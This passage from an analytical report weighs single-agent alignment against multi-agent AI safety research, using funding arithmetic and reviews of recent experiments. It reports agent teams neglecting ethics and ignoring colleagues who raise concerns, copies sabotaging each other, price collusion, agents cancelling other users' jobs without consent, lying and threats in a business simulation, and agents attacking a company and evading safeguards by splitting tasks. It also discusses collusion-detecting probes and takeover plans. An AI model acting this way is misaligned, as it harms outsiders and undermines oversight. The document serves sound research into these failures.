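Kosoy's analysis also complicates the usual view that a future with one powerful AI needs only single-agent alignment. That AI perfectly obeying a single owner would be an example of outcome B. Research on how one system can serve many people would be useful in such a future, though research on how AIs bargain with one another might not be.

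### Complements or substitutes?

The logarithmic model added together the value of alignment work and multi-agent work, so progress in one did not affect the value of the other. But progress in one makes the other more valuable if success requires both (they are complements), and less valuable if either is enough (they are substitutes).

Let s be the chance that alignment succeeds, t the chance that multi-agent safety succeeds, and q the probability of a multipolar future. Assume for now that alignment is all a unipolar future needs. If a multipolar future needs both, the chance of a good outcome is:

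s(1 − q) + qst = s(1 − q + qt)

With q = 0.6, s = 0.4 and t = 0.25, this comes to 22%. Raising t by ten percentage points adds 2.4 points, and raising s by ten adds 5.5. If s is 0.8, raising t by ten points adds 4.8, twice as much, because there are twice as many futures in which alignment has succeeded and only multi-agent safety is lacking.

If either kind of success is enough in a multipolar future, and the two are independent, the chance of a good outcome is:

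s + qt(1 − s)

Multi-agent safety now matters only when alignment has failed. Raising t by ten percentage points adds 3.6 points if s is 0.4, but only 1.2 if s is 0.8.

| Assumption about multipolar futures | Chance alignment succeeds (s) | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from 10 points more s | Gain from 10 points more t | Value of t relative to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 40% | 22% | 5.5 | 2.4 | 44% |
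| Both needed | 80% | 44% | 5.5 | 4.8 | 87% |
| Either is enough | 40% | 49% | 8.5 | 3.6 | 42% |
| Either is enough | 80% | 83% | 8.5 | 1.2 | 14% |

The last column gives the price, relative to a percentage point of s, below which a funder should choose to buy a point of t through multi-agent safety. With s at 40%, that threshold is about 43%, whether alignment and multi-agent safety are both needed or either is enough. With s at 80%, it is 87% if both are needed and 14% if either is enough. Whether both are needed should therefore matter most to people who are optimistic about alignment. Points of t may be cheap because the multi-agent field is small, but nobody has measured the price of either.

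Sourbut and colleagues' proof and the possibility that aligned AIs could lock in bad bargains both support the case that single-AI alignment and multi-agent research are complements. A commenter on Critch's post added to this case by suggesting that atomic alignment may be a prerequisite for some social solutions. For example, an AI can't help two people draft a fair contract unless it reliably does what they ask.

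The research on misaligned AIs' attitudes to conflict fits the formula for substitutes because it is valuable mainly when alignment fails. But the formula counts its success as a good outcome, which greatly overstates its value if people have still lost control of the future. If avoiding the worst kind of failure is worth a tenth as much as a good outcome, the 3.6 points at s = 0.4 are worth only 0.36. For a funder who thinks avoiding that failure is worth twice as much as a good outcome, they are worth 7.2.

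Of the two directions that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni favoured, research on bargaining between aligned AIs is therefore worth more to funders who expect alignment to succeed, while research on spite is worth more to those who expect it to fail. Safe Pareto improvements are partly an exception. They leave every party better off, so even misaligned AIs would have a reason to use them.

The arithmetic also changes if a unipolar future needs multi-user alignment, as Kosoy's analysis implies. Suppose multi-user alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding, and a multipolar future needs both alignment and multi-agent safety. With s at 0.4, the chance of a good outcome falls from 22% to 14%. Raising s by ten percentage points now adds 3.5 points to that chance instead of 5.5, while raising t by ten points still adds 2.4.

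The strongest argument against multi-agent work is that aligned AIs could do it later, and faster. Christiano, an alignment researcher, similarly holds that alignment would resolve most of the multipolar disasters people describe. Suppose both kinds of success are needed, but aligned assistants have an 80% chance of solving the multi-agent problems in time whatever people do now. Today's multi-agent research then matters only in the remaining 20% of cases. With s at 0.4, raising t by ten points adds about 0.5 points instead of 2.4, while raising s by ten points adds 9.1.

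Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept much of this argument. They recommend setting aside questions that AI assistants could answer later and focusing on how to use those assistants to prevent conflict. The remaining risk is that aligned AIs or their overseers make mistakes before the research is done, such as making an irreversible commitment in the first weeks of a negotiation.

How much of this research can be left to the assistants also depends on how good they are at it. In April 2026, DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though newer models may already be better. He also warned that people can't quickly check whether a conceptual argument is correct. His group is building a benchmark to find out which questions it can safely hand over.

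## What do experiments with groups of AI agents say about the two kinds of research?

In recent experiments, better single-agent alignment has often made groups of AI agents safer, but not reliably. When one organisation ran the whole group, a few extra instructions usually removed most of the remaining problem. There is much less evidence on agents that serve rival principals.

Teams of agents working for one principal could exist in either kind of future, but a multipolar future would also have agents working for rival principals. Sourbut and colleagues' proof does not show how often agents that faithfully serve rival principals would leave everyone worse off.

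### Teams that work for one principal

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model by giving both the same twelve jobs. Ten were business proposals based on cases in which US regulators had acted against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. Another job was to build a news recommender, and false stories drew the most views. The last was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment was expensive.

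With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. People rated the ethics of a sample of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing their origin, and gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns.

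Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a newer model, Opus 4.5. These are the changes in ethics scores:

| Task | Single agent's gain from the newer model | Team's gain from the newer model | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

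They conclude that single-agent alignment can close the gap, but not reliably, since the gap on the recommender stayed the same. For a funder, the team's gain matters more than the gap, and teams improved on all three tasks. On the recommender, the team gained as much as the single agent. But Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in more than its alignment, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from alignment work. The two OpenAI models also showed no consistent gap, and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

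In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap in five Claude models. On the two software jobs, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would therefore cost at least $1,445 per patient.

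The newer models did not continue Opus 4.5's progress on this task. Teams running on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caught about 35 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the same models did alone. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the shortfall was 59 points. Yet on the recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from the team's results on a different task.

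Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a shared problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it if they saw it was missing patients. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the recommender gap, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the 84% doesn't establish a cause.

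The tests of possible fixes are stronger evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the fixes at random. A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to focus on safety. In the most reliable fix, the project manager wrote a safety document at the start, and one coder became safety lead, with permission to change any file to make the whole system safe. On the sepsis task, this brought teams up to the level of single agents that had a similar reminder about safety. It also nearly closed the gap on the recommender task for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. Other developers' models may respond differently.

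### Agents that serve different users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, which is one agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios on up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The users wanted different things from a shared resource, but sensible compromises were available. Here are the results for Claude Opus 5:

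| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user | Most effective fix tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | A team lead told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight |
| Queue for software changes | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | A lead and a list of priorities (97%) |
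| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Firmer booking instructions (95%) |
| Group orders and bookings | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often as the team | About half as often as the coordinator | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages, plus notes on each item and acknowledgements from its owner |

Some agents did nothing, especially in large groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents acted too freely, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

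With group orders, the problem was often timing. The user's request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47–67% of the time. Appointing a lead to handle checkout made no difference. When the agent had to read its messages first, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again. Adding the notes and acknowledgements raised this to 79%, but that difference could be due to chance.

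The coordinator could see every user's request and had the authority to settle them all. Paliskara and colleagues were therefore measuring the harm from scattered information and authority as well as from divided loyalties. An unread message can spoil an order even if both agents have the same principal. The fixes also depended on somebody controlling the platform or instructing every agent, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be nobody to do either in systems that arise on their own.

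Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a sharper conflict. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and no information about the other two. With every model tested, the copies soon began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

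In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to choose the language, and the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for. That is a good result if all three users work for the same company, but if they worked for rival companies, the users whose agents lost might call it disloyalty and look for an agent that wouldn't concede.

The same work included a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Current models therefore show the petrol-station problem, and making each agent more faithful wouldn't help the customers.

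A stronger model can also help its principal without helping the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had AI buyers and sellers bargain in a simulated supply chain. GPT-5.2 earned $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. The two sides' combined profit was about $1,500 either way, so the stronger model mainly affected how that profit was split.

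### Do more capable models cooperate better?

The evidence is mixed. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested eight models in a game where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of the same model each held information the others needed, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

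To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%. When the software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer, o3 reached 15%. The model could do the task but didn't share the information it had. A small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information, and explicit instructions helped those that struggled with the task.

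Yadav and colleagues report almost no correlation (0.16) between ability and performance in the game. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result rules out that smarter models always cooperate better, but it doesn't rule out a fairly strong tendency in either direction.

A larger comparison suggests that training affects cooperation more than ability does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell across successive generations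 of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. Within a generation, larger models sometimes cooperated more. Anthropic's leading models, for example, cooperated about 70% of the time and its budget models about 40%.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step contributed less to shared projects than ordinary models did. *CoopEval* (2026) found that modern models of both kinds nearly always chose the selfish option unless the game had a mechanism to encourage cooperation. Repeated play is one such mechanism, so the several rounds in Affonso's games may explain part of the disagreement. A model's willingness to cooperate evidently depends heavily on the rules, so its score in one game is a poor guide to how it would treat a rival company's agent.

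### Can a few cooperative agents change the rest?

If well-trained agents could influence other agents, a developer's ordinary alignment work would also make other people's agents safer. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on persuasive arguments for cooperation. They placed it in a team of five that voted over ten rounds on whether to cooperate with another team or exploit it. Teams with no trained members cooperated 25% of the time, teams with one cooperated 62% of the time, and fully trained teams 96%. When the single trained member could state its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%.

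Influence spread much less easily when agents met in pairs. In a simulated economy, 18% of late-game trades between untrained agents succeeded when no agents in the population were trained, 10% when a fifth were, and 55% when half were. The paper also reports a 92% success rate for trades when every agent was trained, which shows that the training carried over to a new game, but not that cooperation spread to untrained agents.

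Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. An agent trained to argue for exploitation cut cooperation from 62% to 13% in a group of Llama models. An agent that a stranger can talk into cooperating might also be talked into a bad deal, so rival principals would have good reason to make their agents resist persuasion. Hsing and colleagues worked with small models and simple games, and nobody knows whether one cooperative agent would sway a group of frontier models with real money at stake.

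Telling more agents in a group to behave safely can increase the group's harmful behaviour. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) simulated 1,584 groups and found that giving more agents these instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. The increase in Japanese appeared in only one of the three models, and the agents differed in their instructions, not their training.

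### Evidence from real incidents

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three cases in which groups of agents caused or attempted real harm. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face and shared methods on a hidden message board. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, also in a security test, coordinated through public code repositories while trying to get malicious software into an open-source project. In the third case, a hacking group got past Claude's safeguards by splitting a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for different agents.

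Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. In the Hugging Face case, some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. But OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, and it isn't clear how much alignment training those models had received. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. So the incident could be a failure of single-agent alignment that the group made worse.

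All three cases involved agents working for one organisation, so they add little to the evidence about rival principals. Two occurred during tests, not in ordinary use. The cases show that the danger exists outside simulations, but three cases selected because they involved groups can't show how often groups go wrong.

### Cheap fixes or a separate field?

When one principal runs the whole team, the experiments mostly favour simple fixes by developers. Adding a safety lead and a safety document takes a few paragraphs of instructions, which the company running the agents can write itself. Developers already fund some of this research. Several of Shen's co-authors work at Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported both *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together*. Someone still had to test which fixes worked, since a group chat and mutual review sounded just as sensible, but an alignment team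 could do this as one of its projects.

Companies won't always want the fix, because the less safe teams often did better on the business goals. A news site, for example, might prefer the recommender that brings in more views. Outside testing of agent teams could therefore be worth funding even if the remedies are cheap. Anderson says that the safety reports developers publish with new models contain very few tests of groups.

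Rival principals are harder to deal with, because a safety lead needs authority over every agent and competing companies are unlikely to grant it. In the pricing game, a lead chosen by the sellers might make the collusion more efficient. A platform's owner can require agents to read their messages, but two governments' negotiating agents may have no such owner. There is a stronger case for treating work on who should set the rules, and how to get rivals to accept them, as a separate field.

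Ordinary training makes a difference even among competing agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and that it disappeared when the company trained Opus 4.8 without this training. An alignment team could make that change without any new theory of bargaining, though the change may have left the model easier to exploit.

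The distinction also changes the earlier worked example, where multi-agent work had a weight of 0.2 that counted only in multipolar futures, and the best number of people to assign to it was 64 of 600. Suppose half of that weight belongs to problems inside one principal's team. Those problems matter in unipolar futures too, so the best number rises to 83. If developers solve them without outside help, funders only need to cover the other half, and the number falls to 34. Since the known fixes take little work, 34 looks more realistic for a foundation, provided that developers use those fixes.

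### Measuring the exchange rate

None of these experiments measures how much each kind of research improves group safety per dollar. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the group studies it reviews established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A group failure might therefore come from a flaw that more single-agent research would have removed.

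A better study would give copies of one base model different amounts of alignment training and keep their other abilities as similar as possible. It would test each copy alone, then in groups with and without fixes designed for groups. It would also record the resources used for the training and the fixes, including the research needed to develop them. Some groups would serve one principal and others would serve rival principals, with models from several developers. The researchers would need to score harm to outsiders as well as to the principals, or price-fixing would look like successful cooperation.

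Suppose that groups cause harm in 40% of runs. Spending $1 million on single-agent alignment lowers this to 34%, spending it on group fixes lowers it to 30%, and doing both lowers it to 22%. A dollar spent on group fixes then prevents about 1.7 times as much harm in groups as a dollar spent on alignment. The two are also complements, because together they remove 18 points of harm, compared with 16 if their separate effects added up. A funder would still have to count the harm that alignment work prevents when an agent acts alone, which could easily reverse the ranking.

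Measuring this precisely would be expensive. An 80% chance of detecting that two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 17,000 runs of each of the four combinations. Srinivasan and colleagues typically had about 30. A ten-point difference would still require more than 600 runs of each, and in Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios, a team of Opus 5 agents processed an average of 46 million tokens per run. A first study could save money by using simpler tasks and looking only for large effects.

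## Which research pays off however many AI systems there are?

Cheaper alignment methods and interpretability look useful whether there is one powerful AI or many. The usefulness of most work on interaction among AIs depends more on how many there are. But more of that work would still be useful with one powerful AI than its name suggests, because a single developer may run millions of copies of its AI for millions of users. An agenda that is useful in every future isn't necessarily the best one to fund.

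### A test with four futures

To test whether an agenda is robust, ask whether it would help, do nothing or do harm in each of these futures:

- A single AI system dominates.
- One developer dominates and runs many copies of its AI.
- Several developers have powerful AIs, which are aligned.
- Several developers have powerful AIs, which are misaligned.

Here "aligned" and "misaligned" describe how the AIs would turn out without extra alignment research, because that research could turn the last future into the one above it. The extra research helps a lot if the AIs would otherwise have been misaligned, and adds little if they would have been aligned anyway. With one system or one developer, the AI could turn out aligned or misaligned.

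The ratings in this table are judgements and don't come from any source. A reader who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably change several of them.

| Agenda | One system | One developer, many copies | Several developers, aligned AIs | Several developers, misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the alignment tax | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps a lot |
| Interpretability | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
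| Training AIs to follow a specification | Helps | Helps | Helps if it covers other people's agents | Helps |
| Evaluating cooperative and conflict-seeking dispositions | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Bargaining theory and safe Pareto improvements | Almost nothing | Helps a little | Helps | Helps, mostly by making conflict less destructive |
| Identity and reputation systems for agents | Nothing | Helps a little | Helps | Could help or harm |
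| Computational social choice | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Nothing |
| Agent foundations | Might help | Might help | Helps a little | Helps only if it leads to cheap methods |
| Plans for one project to act for the world | Could help or harm | Could help or harm | Harms | Harms |

### The alignment tax with one leader or many

The alignment tax is the extra money, time or computing power developers need, or the performance they give up, to build an AI that does what people want rather than one that doesn't. In *Poll*, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021) asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum which variables matter most for how AI turns out, and the tax was one of the answers. A commenter suggested that reducing the tax works the same way in unipolar and multipolar scenarios.

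An alignment researcher made a fuller version of this argument in reply to Addison, who had asked what to prioritise in a slow, multipolar world. The researcher called alignment research a top priority in both worlds, but with a different goal in each. If one project is going to win a fast race, some contenders will accept the tax and others won't, and the goal is for one that accepts it to win. If many projects will have powerful AI, nearly all of them have to accept it. They might all accept 1% more training time, but few would accept a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing.

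The leader in a race can use a slower, safer method and still win if the delay is shorter than its lead. The two-point gap between leading models in autumn 2026 amounts to a lead of about seven weeks. A safe method that takes 10% longer would add about five weeks to a year-long project, so the leader could use it and still finish first, but with a method that takes 20% longer, the leader would finish ten weeks later and lose.

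When there are many developers, the alignment tax matters because it affects how many of them refuse to accept it. Suppose each developer has a 70% chance of accepting a large tax and a 95% chance of accepting a small one. If only one developer matters, lowering the tax raises the chance of success from 70% to 95%. If five developers decide independently and all of them must accept the tax, the chance rises from 17% to 77%. If four out of five is enough, it rises from 53% to 98%. In this example, lowering the tax helps more when there are many developers. Regulation would change these figures, since a law could make all five accept the tax together.

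The two jobs also require delivering the research differently. A secret method is enough if the laboratory that has it wins, but with many developers the method has to be public and simple enough for a mediocre team to use. According to the reply to Addison, getting everyone to agree on best practice could add years or even decades.

Addison doubted that a trillion-dollar company would spend 10% of its budget on safety without a lot of public pressure. The other side pointed out that companies have their own reasons to pay, such as keeping control of their AIs and avoiding lawsuits. Both points favour research that makes safety cheaper, because a company is more likely to spend 1% of its budget out of self-interest than 10%.

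Making safety easier to achieve could also lead companies to release powerful AI sooner. Critch made this point about research on coping with unfamiliar conditions, arguing that reliability largely decides when a product ships, so progress mostly makes it ship sooner. A commenter replied that companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case making reliability easier to achieve would also make their products more reliable. This reply is more plausible for ordinary products than for a close race, where a company may use any time it saves to get ahead.

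### Looking inside models, and telling them how to behave

Interpretability helps people check whether an AI is trying to do something it shouldn't. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely towards safety uses that could be useful within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that only reads text can miss more, whether there is one powerful AI or many.

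The risk of collusion among agents is another reason to study their internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of individual agents, then combined the agents' scores to judge whether any of them were colluding. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude. One of the tests was blackjack, where colluding agents used hidden signals to share what they knew about the cards.

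On the blackjack test, the best method for each model scored a randomly chosen colluding run above a randomly chosen honest one at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet, reading transcripts with a few of the probes' training examples as a guide, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. But no method was best on every task, so anyone who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse than the 99% figure. The probes worked only partly on collusion that arose without instructions. Text monitoring most needs supplementing there, because in one such setting the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

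These probes need access to the internal activity of every agent in the group. A developer running its own copies has that access. Rival developers would have to share results or let a regulator run the monitors, and they may refuse because internal activity could reveal trade secrets. Interpretability is useful in all four futures, but it is easiest to use against collusion when a single developer runs all the agents.

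A specification is a written account of how an AI should behave. Training AIs to follow one helps in any future where somebody writes a good one, but an AI that follows it when working alone may not follow it in a team. In the sepsis experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues tried telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and separately tried requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. Neither closed the gap between the team and a single agent. Combining one safety lead with a shared safety document worked, even in the worst tenth of runs.

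A specification written for one assistant and one user may therefore need extra sections on teams and on how to treat an agent that works for somebody else. Without guidance on other people's agents, several developers' AIs could each follow their specifications and still clash. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* lists the link between model specifications and agents' tendency to cooperate as an open research topic. Adding these sections would take little work compared with the training that every developer does anyway.

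### Testing dispositions and keeping records

Tests of whether an AI tends to cooperate or seek conflict are useful whenever it interacts with other agents, including copies of itself. They have some use even for a lone system, because the Center on Long-Term Risk is also concerned about spite and sadism in an AI with no remaining opponents.

Evaluators need to measure an AI's willingness to cheat separately from the size of its demands. Affonso found that models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when they bargained. A developer could therefore release an AI that never betrays a partner but insists on 60% of whatever is being divided, and two such AIs would be unable to agree on a split.

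Agents' dispositions matter less if the rules reward cooperation. *CoopEval* tested several such rules, including a reputation system in which models kept meeting new partners and could see each partner's record. An agent with a good record attracts cooperation, so even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate. Researchers disagree about whether the record should also show whom the agent was dealing with. People seem to judge one another mainly by what they did. But without information about the partner, an agent that refuses to help a cheat can look like a cheat itself, so agents have less reason to punish cheating.

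The most effective rules were contracts, which attach payments to particular actions, and mediators, which are trusted third parties that act for any player who delegates to them. Cooperation based on repeated play fell drastically when partners kept changing, a condition any reputation system has to handle. When *CoopEval* simulated a population in which the higher-earning models became more common, cooperation rose under these rules. This is encouraging for a future with misaligned AIs because the rules don't depend on goodwill, although somebody has to enforce the contract or run a mediator that both sides trust.

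Contracts and reputations between organisations require identity systems, which show who each agent belongs to. A single developer mostly knows its own copies already, so it needs identity systems mainly to spot hijacked agents or impostors. If AIs are misaligned, these systems could make it easier to police bad agents, or easier for those agents to find reliable accomplices.

### How safe Pareto improvements work

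*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses an example to show how an agreement can leave every party at least as well off. Two countries both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to claim the desert or hold back. If both send armies, a devastating war follows. Neither country can predict what the commissions will do.

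The countries can agree to bind both commissions to a different choice: send a leader without an army to claim the desert, or hold back. If both leaders claim it, no war follows. But the commissions must treat that clash as if it were as bad as war:

| What the commissions decide | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on under the agreement | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
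| Both claim the desert | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| One claims it, the other holds back | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both hold back | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, which is one equilibrium of the game, they clash one time in sixteen. The agreement then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how often the commissions claim the desert, because the agreement leaves them better off whenever a clash would have happened and no worse off otherwise.

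This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because a negotiator that knows a clash is harmless may demand more unless its instructions make it care about the pretended loss. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight instead of two armies, as a possible historical precedent, and suggests that AIs could let a simulated war settle a dispute.

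*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between players. In its version of the game of Chicken, two players who both dare lose 9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. Player 2 can also concede outright, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this without compensation, but it has the largest combined payoff, so both players could gain from it if Player 1 paid Player 2.

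To arrange this, the players each choose the word "dare" or "swerve". The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have already committed to what they will do for each pair. If Player 1 says "dare" and Player 2 says "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both say "dare", a lottery gives a 5-in-12 chance of a real clash and otherwise makes both swerve, for an average loss of 2 each. Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so nobody is worse off and the players have the same reasons for caution. The clash has to stay harmful, or both players would have more reason to dare.

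Another scheme brings in an outsider. In the desert dispute, the two countries could commit to sharing the oil peacefully whatever words they choose, for a total of 2. If both say "claim", they also pay an outsider 8 between them, which leaves each with −3, the same as in a war. An outsider who expected both to say "claim" one time in sixteen would pay 0.5 in advance for the right to collect. The countries keep that money, and nobody destroys anything. The scheme works in almost any game where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, as long as they can transfer payoffs and the outsider can trust them to pay.

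Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Payments made safe improvements much more common and larger. Random payoffs may be nothing like those in a real dispute between AIs, so the experiment is better evidence of which methods are stronger than of how often they would prevent a conflict. Payments also tend to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, since each prefers the one that benefits it most, and if they can't agree, they return to the original dispute.

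Each side would also have to choose to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that bargain as before but, if they clash, look for an outcome that both prefer. DiGiovanni explains that the argument that each agent would choose such a program assumes that agents commit at the same time and can check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. It also assumes that an agent doesn't expect rivals who opt out to bargain harder against it. Early AIs in a hurry may not meet these conditions.

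Even so, this research is unusually robust to misalignment. DiGiovanni notes that misaligned AIs have no clear reason to sabotage it, since they benefit from it too. That matters if researchers plan to hand much of the work to AI assistants. People also benefit if conflict between the AIs would have harmed them, but a safe Pareto improvement between two misaligned AIs doesn't return control to people.

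### What multi-agent work can do under a single developer

A developer with no rivals would still have to decide how copies of its AI interact. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who can make Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Usually the better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, but sometimes one game is better than another however the players would act. A company could use this reasoning to choose the rules by which a thousand copies share a computing budget. It could also impose those rules, whereas rivals would have to commit to them voluntarily. This reasoning is less useful to the company than to rivals, because the company can often just put one agent in charge.

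Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that such problems are real, because every agent in a team ran on the same model and worked towards the same goal. Copies may also share flaws, so a lone developer can't rely on one copy to catch another's mistake.

A single AI may also have to serve many people who disagree. Computational social choice, which Critch rated highly, could help it combine their wishes through algorithms for group decisions. Kosoy argued that an AI built to obey one user would be a poor substitute for one built to serve many. The interface that passed the public's wishes to the AI would be a single point of failure, and anyone who hijacked it would have enormous power. Somebody would also have to decide by hand whose wishes to include and how to combine them. Computational social choice would matter less if each person had their own AI, and misaligned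 AIs would have no reason to respect a vote.

Finally, a singleton might meet AIs from another civilisation and need to bargain with them. This is a weak reason to fund bargaining research now, because the singleton would probably have a very long time to prepare and would be far better at the theory than people are. Today's research would matter only if the singleton might make a binding commitment before thinking it through.

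### Research that depends on the number of AIs

Agent foundations, the basic theory of agents and their decisions, is hard to rate because applying its results could take few or many extra resources. Addison thought that a slow, multipolar world favours work on neural networks instead. The reply was that this follows only if the theory would lead to safe AI with a high alignment tax. Such a method would be almost useless if many developers had to adopt it, and would help a single winner only if its lead was very long. The reply also pointed out that people often associate a multipolar future with short timelines and AI built from today's neural networks. Those two assumptions count against slow theoretical work, but either could hold in a unipolar future.

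Research on plans that need a single project to act for the world is the clearest case of research whose value depends on how many AI systems there are. In one version, the first laboratory with an aligned AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. This could prevent a catastrophe if the project is far ahead and has good intentions. Critch objected that this plan amounts to taking over the world in the name of safety. If several projects are similarly advanced, rivals may see the preparations as a threat and attack first or cut corners to catch up, so the plan could do harm before anyone carries it out.

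Other unipolar priorities would be less valuable in a future with many AI systems, but not harmful. Addison's list included getting governments to care about safety in case they nationalised the laboratories. That would still help if there were many developers, but one well-informed government could no longer determine the outcome alone. Conversely, technology for checking that rival blocs are keeping a treaty has little use once only one bloc is left.

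### When a robust agenda is a poor buy

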